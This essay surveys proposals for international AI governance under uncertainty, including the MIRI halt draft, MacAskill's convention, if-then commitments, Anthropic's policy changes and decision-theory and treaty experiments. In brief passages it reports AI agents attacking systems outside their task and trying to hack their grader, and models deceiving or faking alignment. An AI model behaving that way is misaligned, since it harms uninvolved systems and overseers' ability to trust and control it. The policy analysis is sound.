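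These four debates are less conclusive than they look, because the people who raised the alarm were right in all of them. Including alarms that came to nothing might lead to a different conclusion. A request for evidence can be reasonable even when its motive is bad, so it is fairer to ask those who want more evidence what finding would change their minds and who will look for it. Casper and colleagues apply something like this test to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues. They complain that its milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are so vague that nobody could say whether researchers had reached them.

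The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' paper is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, and is comparable to requiring nutrition labels on food. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which would produce the missing evidence.

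They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the United Kingdom had only one of the 15, a national AI institute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of common ground among AI researchers, also urges policymakers to set up developer reporting that generates evidence.

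Poorly targeted process rules do less harm than poorly targeted bans. If a compute threshold triggers registration, setting it in the wrong place means that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. If it triggers a ban, the same mistake could stop useful work and miss dangerous work. Casper and colleagues therefore make a good case for a strong agency that can compel developers to register, report and admit inspectors, but a much weaker case for one that begins by prohibiting things.

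### The fullest plan for acting now

The MIRI draft of November 2025 begins with prohibitions. Its four authors want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to develop it safely. They say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that no government should accept such a risk. A halt has some public support. According to the draft's conference version, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

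The United States and China would lead the agreement, and ideally nearly every other state would join. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others, and each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general. States that stayed outside would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
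|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers hand over code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of older models with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
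| Running a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

The authors set the ceiling low to leave a margin of safety in case better methods made smaller training runs dangerous. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the level at which monitoring starts and two years to reach the ceiling, so the authors think groups of chips up to this size can safely stay outside the system.

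A limit on computation would not be enough, because better methods get more out of the same chips. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring feasible. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

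Governments would locate chips through sales records, satellite images, electricity use and whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum. Inspectors would continuously monitor declared data centres and could rerun a company's computations to check its account of them. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The timetable is ambitious and not entirely consistent. Under the draft's main text, states would have 120 days to move every covered group of chips into declared sites, but the estimate in an appendix for finding the smallest groups is two years.

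The rules for surprise inspections have a larger gap. A state under suspicion would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had agreed by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to watch the other.

Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres, including those of states that never joined. An agreement that restricts the wrong training runs could do the most harm through this enforcement, because a state might bomb a data centre that posed no threat.

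The paper acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this, and it sketches a hypothetical gradual start. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth of six stages. In the fifth, researchers would work on making superintelligence safe, and in the sixth, the world would carefully build it.

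### If the draft's assumptions fail

If the ceiling on training turned out to be too high, the director-general could use an emergency power to lower it at once. The same power covers the size of unmonitored groups of chips and the boundaries of restricted research. Any such change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could keep an outdated limit in place, whether it had become too loose or too strict. The technical body would test newly trained models to see whether the limits still made sense, and members would review the whole agreement every three years.

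Other failures would be harder to repair. The draft assumes that building dangerous AI takes thousands of specialised chips. Its authors concede that the agreement would fail if researchers succeeded with an approach that needed far fewer. They define AI broadly, partly because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage people to look for such an approach. They also see early signs that developers can gain more by running models for longer, which they consider much harder to supervise than training. They think the agreement would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but might not if they delayed.

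An early ban could also last too long. The draft has no end date and suggests only broad conditions for lifting the limits, such as expert consensus that safety methods for superintelligence work. Finke warns that a cap without a defined end may continue after the risks have gone, and that some people may spend money to keep it. Finke would instead fix a period in advance and create a new organisation at its start. When the period ended, that organisation would set the conditions under which development could safely continue.

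A limit that binds only one side might raise the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, a leading country caps its own monthly risk while its rival keeps racing. This makes the leader safer but the world more dangerous, because the cap slows the leader mainly in the late stages, when systems are most capable, and lets the rival draw level. The MIRI plan would avoid this by requiring both countries to stop, which makes it safer but much harder to start.

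### A smaller agency that could start without the superpowers

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall (2026) call for a blueprint for a far more modest body, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Chesterman is a professor at the National University of Singapore and Hall at the University of Southampton, and both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. They were writing in July 2026, as the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting, help governments strengthen their own regulators, and offer a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. They say it would not license every model.

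Chesterman and Hall would begin with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". They name Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the countries that could build momentum. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but the coalition could start without them. Chesterman and Hall see AI governance mainly as a contest between public authority and private companies, in which all states face similar difficulties.

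Their agency would have weak powers, at least at first, so someone can support acting quickly without supporting strong powers. It could open soon and would collect the evidence that Casper and colleagues say is missing. But the companies building the most capable models might share little with an agency that their own governments had not joined, and the agency could not order anyone to stop building them.

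A false alarm would damage this agency less than MIRI's, because its founders would not have to stake their reputations on a particular disaster. Chesterman and Hall think the first crisis could take many forms, including a cyberattack, a financial shock, sudden job losses, a biological incident, or something nobody has foreseen. Shared tests and incident reports would help somewhat in most of these cases.

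## The case for building up in steps, with later steps agreed in advance

An agency that starts with weak powers, like the one Chesterman and Hall propose, may never get stronger ones. People who favour building in steps therefore want states to found a modest agency now and to agree at the same time on what would trigger the later steps.

Two people can sign a conditional promise without agreeing on how likely the condition is, which is an advantage under deep uncertainty. Suppose a treaty requires developers to pause if an AI system gains a certain dangerous ability. One minister expects such a system next year and signs because she wants the pause. Another thinks it is fifty years away and signs because he expects only to pay for some tests. But because the second minister never expected a pause, he may look for a way out if the system does arrive next year.

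### A convention called when progress takes off

In January 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, published *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*. He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period when AI speeds up technological development, including its own, about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Governments might have to deal with the results within a few years or even months. MacAskill presented the plan as unfinished work he did not intend to continue, so many details are missing.

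The plan begins with a threshold that marks the start of the explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it, using scores on AI tests, investment in AI and economic statistics as guidelines. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month once the panel declared this.

During that month, the United States would host an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and refrained from hostile acts, such as stealing the weights of American models (the numbers that make up a trained system). MacAskill considers China and some European countries the most important guests. They would contribute ideas, but he expects the United States would make the decisions, much as it wrote almost all of the UN Charter.

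Delegates would draft treaties on matters with little or no existing regulation. Some would concern AI itself, including limits on further development, spending on safety, and how many people should have access to superintelligent systems. Others would cover its consequences, such as new weapons of mass destruction, claims to resources in space, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police officers. The delegates would also consider what rights, if any, digital beings should have, and take up unforeseen problems. The plan deals with mis-targeting by leaving the choice of targets until then.

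A month is very short for so many treaties. MacAskill expects that a planned convention would encourage research institutes to work on the issues beforehand, just as people often do most of the work on a new country's constitution before the convention meets. Delegates could also extend the meeting.

MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI systems pose a serious risk of taking over and before one country is far more powerful than the rest. Rivals could then still pressure the leader by withholding essential equipment, threatening to steal its models or, at the extreme, threatening nuclear retaliation. He also wants it to come late enough that politicians can see an explosion approaching within their normal planning period, and that AI systems can help delegates deliberate. These requirements may conflict, because the evidence that finally convinces politicians could be a system that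 already gives one country a decisive advantage.

MacAskill considers the objections that the explosion would be far advanced before the delegates met if it took days or weeks, and that ordinary politics could handle it if it were very slow. He thinks it would most likely take a few months to a few years, and suggests that if the pause were agreed in advance, it could start as soon as the panel made its declaration. He also concedes that a country only a few months ahead might think a one-month pause would give up too much of its lead. Finke estimates that America leads by seven months, so a one-month pause that China did not join would cut the lead to about six, and each extension would cut it by another month.

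The United States might also refuse to pause because it could get all the power by carrying on. MacAskill replies that pausing would make other countries less likely to steal its models, interrupt its supplies or attack first. He adds that American leaders may fear what an intelligence explosion would do to their own positions. These are fairly good reasons to talk for a month, but weaker ones to obey the resulting treaties once the country is far ahead. To make the treaties enforceable, MacAskill suggests that delegates could require further AI development to take place in an international collaboration. The leader would give up much more by agreeing to that than by pausing for a month.

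A reader commenting on the plan pointed out that MacAskill does not discuss what would happen if there were no intelligence explosion. Governments might wait for one while neglecting dangers that build up gradually. The panel might also declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. The reader added that some countries might make larger concessions because they expected never to have to honour them, as the second minister did.

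A false declaration would delay development by a month and lose the panel some of its credibility, whereas a missed one would defeat the plan's purpose. The panel would therefore have reason to call the convention early. It might already have faced this decision. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Some experts would probably have said that this met the threshold, while others would have waited for the faster progress to appear in economic statistics.

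### A treaty first and protocols later

Under a framework convention, states first agree on aims and procedures in a treaty, then negotiate and sign separate protocols with the binding detail, as they have done on climate change. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose one for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

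The proposed convention would commit states to sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. It would establish a regular conference of its members and perhaps little else, because leaving other institutions to its protocols might help states agree quickly.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would adopt a first protocol, on public safety, as soon as possible rather than wait for a warning event, perhaps with a small group of states. It would create a strong agency almost at once. The steps would be in how strictly the agency treated AI systems, which the protocol would sort into four tiers. Systems with negligible global risk would face no common rules. Those with a manageable risk would need licences that met global standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build and run systems in the third tier, whose risk was higher but still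 tolerable. Nobody could build a system with an unacceptable risk until better safety methods had reduced that risk.

The same treaty could therefore lead to very different amounts of regulation. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, national governments could handle most systems, and the laboratory would have little to do. If AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it, many of the most capable systems would move into the laboratory, which would itself refrain from developing the most powerful ones.

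A council would make the political decision about how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would assess how much risk each type of system posed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody can yet make an equivalent estimate for AI, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that the methods are in their infancy.

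When scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base decisions on the most conservative estimates within a reasonable range. Informed people disagree so widely about AI that this rule could put nearly every advanced system in the top tier from the start. To prevent that, the commission would have to dismiss the most pessimistic estimates as unreasonable, and it would then be making much of the political decision that the plan reserves for the council.

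### If-then commitments and how one company's fared

Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a given capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay release or further development if those safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise malicious people so well that they have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer could release such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get this help from it. The developer would also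 have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A company that could not meet these conditions should not even keep the model.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build the weapon, but they can give people laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. The easy tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous, because a model that fails them probably cannot replace an expert, while one that passes may still be unable to guide a novice through months of practical work. Karnofsky therefore suggests that the duty start when a model seems close to the tripwire.

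*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) followed this with six capabilities that might deserve such commitments. Karnofsky had already warned that current choices might look ill-conceived in a year or two, and that the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents. Some safeguards may be useful even if the trigger is wrong. Protecting models from theft, for example, helps against many dangers, including some nobody has thought of.

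Companies tried the idea before governments did. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported.

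The policy had partly worked. It led Anthropic to develop better ways of blocking requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and in May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to the relevant models. But when it announced the new version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) called preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models came out before such studies were finished. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but the evidence was too weak to persuade other companies and governments to follow.

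The company also blamed slow government action, and said that some safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky supported the change and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Mowshowitz thought it more honest to break the commitments openly than silently. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic had presented its policy as unconditional, with no hint that it depended on what rivals did.

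Anthropic kept its promise to add safeguards but gave up its promise to stop, which would have been a far greater sacrifice. A treaty would remove one reason to break such a promise, because rivals would have to stop too, but it would not make the tests any clearer.

People may also get used to things they once found alarming. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment, written in 2020, to pause if AI systems seemed deceptive or pretended to be aligned with their developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and development has continued. This is weak evidence about how real commitments would fare, since the author chose the conditions after seeing what happened.

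### Amodei's sequence

Amodei's 2026 essays describe a series of steps from a developer's point of view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might help produce biological weapons or escape human control, but did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. He cites the Collingridge dilemma and says detailed laws might well have imposed pointless requirements while missing the main dangers. He has seen the same problem in Anthropic's own safety policies, and says a rigid list can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little.

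Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. This evidence would help legislators write better-targeted laws later. California and New York passed such laws in 2025 with the company's support.

By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage frontier AI could do to computer security. He proposed that independent testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would have officials review the criteria at least yearly and eventually replace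 compute thresholds with capability thresholds, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Amodei said that stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He did not say how to tell when that had happened, and he advised against acting before the evidence justified it. Three months later, he called for companies to slow down.

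Amodei's reasons were AI's growing role in its own development and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The steps could overlap, and Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

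In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He also welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made "little sense", because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He may be right about the laboratory research, but governments could have used that time to begin the slow work of founding an agency.

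His June and September essays also show the risk of choosing each step only when it becomes necessary, because he called for stronger measures before legislators could have finished the June ones. His sequence would fit the third position better if governments had agreed beforehand on what should start each step. The sequence also does not clearly lead to an international agency. In June he proposed a coalition of democracies in which every state would keep full authority over its own affairs.

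Anthropic also has money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A shared limit on pace could help the leader stay ahead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". The rules he supports would bind his own company too. His motives do not settle whether he is right about the danger, but they are a good reason for someone else to decide when each step begins.

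### Who decides, and whether a state would comply

| Plan | Trigger | Who decides that it has occurred | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | The start of an intelligence explosion | A panel of experts | A one-month American pause and treaty talks |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues' protocol | A system's risk exceeds an agreed level | A scientific commission, using levels set by a council | A licence, confinement to a joint laboratory, or a ban |
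| If-then commitments | A model has, or is close to, a named capability | The developer at first; later perhaps auditors and regulators | Stronger safeguards, or delay |
| Amodei's June proposal | Tests suggest an unacceptable risk | The government, advised by outside testers | The government blocks release |

Another plan from 2024, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, would leave the decision to national AI safety institutes, which test models for their governments. Institutes in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere would decide when AI was too close to escaping human control. One commenter complained that this left the crucial details for later. The plan also gives the decision to bodies that answer to the governments competing to develop AI. If the American and Chinese institutes disagreed about whether to stop, each country could suspect the other of protecting its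 own developers.

Drafters could tie the start of a later step to a number, such as a test score or an amount of computing power. Governments would find a number harder to dispute, but it might soon stop matching the danger, and developers could aim to stay just below it. If a panel decides instead, it can take new evidence into account, though countries that lose a decision will question its judgement. In both cases, whoever decides will need information from the companies whose work they might stop.

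Even a correct decision may come when the leading state is least willing to obey it. A commenter on *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, another version of the treaty proposal, described the plan as racing "to the brink" and hoping to stop there. Karnofsky allows for a similar problem by letting a developer abandon its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. This escape clause protects careful developers, but in a close race each side could use the other's escape to justify its own.

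Penalties would make AI evaluators more effective. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. A national law could give AI evaluators the same backing. No court or police force could enforce a treaty between the United States and China in this way, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues list enforcement among the questions they have not solved.

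Compliance is therefore more likely when a trigger requires only a small step. States could set a low bar for exchanging information or holding an emergency meeting, and require much stronger evidence for a ban. They could also do some of the work in advance, including work on verification, since a country is unlikely to stop unless it can see that its rival has stopped. In 2026, the American think tank IFP proposed that the United States use its existing talks with China to draft guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways of checking compliance, while national AI institutes developed the technical means of verification. The proposal was meant to give countries the option to cooperate later. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that such preparation is worthwhile despite substantial uncertainty about the risks.

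## What theory and experiments say about acting before the facts are known

Economists have studied the value of waiting for information since the 1970s, and their work helps to identify when waiting is better than acting. The simplest models have one decision-maker, as if a single government could found an AI agency for the whole world. Real agencies need many states, each of which would prefer that others pay, so later researchers added bargaining to the theory and tested some of its predictions on groups of students.

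### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A planner who builds on the land cannot restore it after learning that people valued it wild, but a planner who waits can still build if it turns out that they did not. Waiting therefore has option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, which a comparison of average values leaves out. This gain exists even for a planner who does not mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result in 1974.

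Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. Sceptics of an early AI agency think this is a reason to wait, because an agency, like a development built on wilderness, would be hard to undo. But inaction can be irreversible too. If a government restricts pollution and later finds the limits unnecessary, it can lift them, but an ecosystem lost to pollution may never recover. In that case, the same reasoning favours acting early. For AI, the choice depends largely on whether a bad treaty would be harder to undo than the damage from an AI system that nobody controls.

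The basic result also assumes an all-or-nothing choice, whereas governments can found an agency with few powers or many. Economists have found the result less dependable when the planner can choose how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the result holds more widely than most had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

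### A worked example

Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be type A or type B, and founders have to design an agency for one of them. The agency is worth 100 if they choose correctly and 20 if they choose wrongly, since its engineers and contacts might still be of some use. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

An agency founded now has an even chance of targeting the right danger, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 on average. A government that waits will learn which danger is real and target it, but with probability *q* it will act too late and the agency will be worth nothing, so waiting is worth 100(1 − *q*) on average. With no risk of being late, waiting would be worth 40 more than founding now. That advantage disappears when *q* reaches 0.4, so waiting is better only if the government puts the chance of being too late below 40%.

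Suppose that members can correct a wrongly aimed agency with probability *r*, after which it is worth the full 100. Founding now is worth 60 + 40*r*, and waiting is better only if *q* is below 0.4(1 − *r*). If members have a 50% chance of correcting a mistake, the limit on *q* falls from 40% to 20%.

A wrongly aimed agency might also be worse than none. For example, it could block a better agency or start a conflict over a harmless data centre. If such an agency is worth −20 and members cannot correct it, founding now is worth only 40, and waiting is better as long as *q* is below 60%. If it does as much harm as a good agency does good, founding now is worth nothing on average, so waiting is better unless it is certain to be too late.

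| Value of a wrongly aimed agency | No chance of correction | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| −20 | 60% | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| −100 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Each percentage in the table is the highest risk of being too late at which waiting still makes sense. The chance to correct mistakes matters most when they are harmful. A 75% chance of correction lowers the limit by 30 percentage points in the top row and by 75 in the bottom row. Someone who fears a harmful agency therefore has the most to gain from making it easy to change. The main evidence on *q* is how long states have taken to found agencies, and the main evidence on *r* is how easily they have changed the mandates of existing ones.

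The example favors waiting because it assumes that the government always learns which danger is real, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the deepest disagreements about AI to persist. If waiting has only a 50% chance of settling the question, and the government must otherwise guess as it would today, waiting is worth 80(1 − *q*). With no chance of correction, the limit on *q* falls from 40% to 25%. The example also assumes that information arrives by itself, whereas an agency that registers models and inspects laboratories would produce some of it.

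In other ways the example understates the value of waiting. An agency founded late might still be of some use, and a government could prepare while it waits, which is a large part of the case for building an agency in steps. If *q* is 50%, founding now is worth 60 and waiting is worth 50. But if trained inspectors and a draft treaty would cut *q* to 30%, waiting would be worth 70, less the cost of the preparations.

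### When nobody can supply the odds

Under deep uncertainty, nobody can say what *q* is. One adviser may put it at 5% and another at 80%, because they have different ideas of how AI will develop. A minister could average the two and get 42.5%, slightly above the limit in the simplest version of the example, but neither adviser believes that figure. A third adviser's estimate could easily bring the average below the limit and reverse the decision.

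Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed a different approach, which they called robust decision-making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Analysts use a computer to generate many plausible futures from assumptions that people dispute, rather than first agreeing on the most likely one. They test each plan in every future and calculate how far it falls short of the best plan for that future. They look for a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, search for those in which it fails badly, revise it, and test it again. The resulting plans often change course as information arrives.

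The worked example can be used for a small version of this. Suppose governments could also found a general agency that would be worth 60 whichever danger turned out to be real. Its average value is the same as that of a specialised agency founded now. The table gives each option's shortfall from the best available choice.

| Future | Specialised agency now | General agency now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
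| The early guess is right, and waiting would be in time | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| The early guess is wrong, and waiting would be in time | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| The early guess is right, and waiting would be too late | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| The early guess is wrong, and waiting would be too late | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The general agency never falls short by more than 40, compared with 80 for the specialised agency and 100 for waiting. This result doesn't require an estimate of *q*. However, a rule that considers only the worst shortfall strongly favours compromises. It would still choose a general agency worth just 25, even though a specialised one would be worth 60 on average. That is a good reason to look at the whole range of futures, as Lempert and colleagues recommend.

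Their method still depends on judgement. Analysts choose which futures to include, and they cannot include a danger that nobody has thought of. People who disagree about *q* will probably also disagree about the value of a wrongly aimed agency. But the method can replace a hard question with an easier one. In the simplest version of the example, the advisers need to agree only on whether *q* is above or below 40%.

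### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

When many states negotiate, uncertainty can help them agree. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people choosing lasting rules often cannot tell how those rules will affect them. Behind this "veil of uncertainty", a person will tend to accept rules that are tolerable for everyone, since she may end up in anyone's position. In 1994 Oran Young, a scholar of international institutions, applied the idea to environmental agreements between states. A country that does not know whether it will lead or trail in AI might likewise accept equal inspection rights that it would refuse if it were sure of leading.

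Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, notes that neither work stated the argument mathematically, and does so. In the model, two countries suffer from shared pollution, and the amount each gains from the total reduction is random. Kolstad measures how hard it is to reach an agreement by the payment one country would have to make to the other for both to gain from the plan that is best for the two together.

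If the two countries face equal costs and do not yet know their benefits, each expects to gain from the plan, so neither has to be paid to join. Once they know, the country that benefits less will lose from the plan if its benefit is below about 71% of the other's. Kolstad's equations imply that this happens about 71% of the time (the two figures match because of the arithmetic). In those cases, the country that benefits less has to be paid to join an agreement that both would have signed before they knew their benefits.

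Kolstad leaves out treaties whose duties depend on what turns out to be true, which resemble the triggers in plans for building an AI agency in steps. He says such treaties, or direct payments, would largely eliminate the bargaining problem, but he thinks political realities make both difficult. He also reports contrary views. Richard Cooper studied a century of public health agreements and concluded that countries were unlikely to cooperate systematically while costs were definite and benefits uncertain. Keisuke Iida argued that governments find it hard to coordinate when they do not know how the international economy works.

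### When learning reduces cooperation

With only two countries, neither can free-ride on a treaty between others. Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements*, modeled any number of countries, which first decide whether to join a treaty and then how much to cut emissions. The countries may learn the facts before joining, after joining but before acting, or never. Finus and Pintassilgo concluded that the conditions under which ignorance helps are "rather the exception than the rule". The model also appears in their 2009 working paper of the same title.

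Better information always helps a country choose sensible cuts. But if it reveals that the gains are unequal, countries with little to gain stay out. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on what the countries are uncertain about and whether members can pay one another.

| What countries do not know | Result without payments | Result with payments |
|---|---|---|
| How large the benefits are | Learning helps | The same, because all countries benefit equally |
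| Who will benefit | With four or more countries, the more they learn, the worse the result | With ten or more countries, learning before joining is best |
| Both | With fewer than 32 countries, joining first and learning afterwards is best | With five or more countries, learning before joining is best |

Payments can turn differences between countries into an advantage. If one country can cut emissions cheaply and another benefits greatly from the cuts, the second can pay the first and both gain. In *Uncertainty and Climate Treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2009) also reached more favourable conclusions about learning when they modelled different world regions and allowed payments between them.

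The bottom row is probably the closest to AI, since governments know neither how large the dangers are nor who would suffer most from them. Without payments between members, and with a modest number of countries, the best sequence is to join now and set the limits once the facts are known, which is roughly how a framework convention works. However, real countries can usually leave after learning that they have a bad deal, which the model does not allow. Participation in the model is also low, with no more than about three countries joining unless members can pay one another.

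The model also differs from the dispute over AI because Finus and Pintassilgo assume that all countries hold the same beliefs about the odds, which is not the case under deep uncertainty. They cite Frankel and Rockett, who argued that governments with different models of the economy could coordinate their policies and end up worse off than if each had acted alone. An AI treaty could likewise leave its signatories worse off if one feared terrorists and another feared machines that nobody controlled.

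### Cooperation near an unknown threshold

Some disasters begin at a threshold, such as the temperature at which an ice sheet collapses. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) used a laboratory game to test how groups behave when they do not know exactly where the threshold is, or how much damage crossing it would do.

Students in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and give them to the group. Every player received €0.05 for each chip anyone gave. In the simplest version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, or 15 per player, and that every player would lose €15 if the group gave fewer. In other versions, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, or the number of chips needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Players could announce non-binding targets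 and pledges beforehand.

Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold, but not knowing the size of the loss made little difference. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else gives their share, a player who keeps back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15. Barrett, who developed the underlying theory, writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip cuts the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. The player who gives it pays €1 and gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the €0.05 return. But the chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone wants someone else to pay for it.

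The theory also predicts that, with these payoffs, cooperation can survive uncertainty about the threshold if the range of possible values is no wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on 500 students, with ten groups for each range, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
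|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Groups facing a range of 145 to 155 chips did somewhat better than the table suggests, because the six that did not make themselves safe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group failed.

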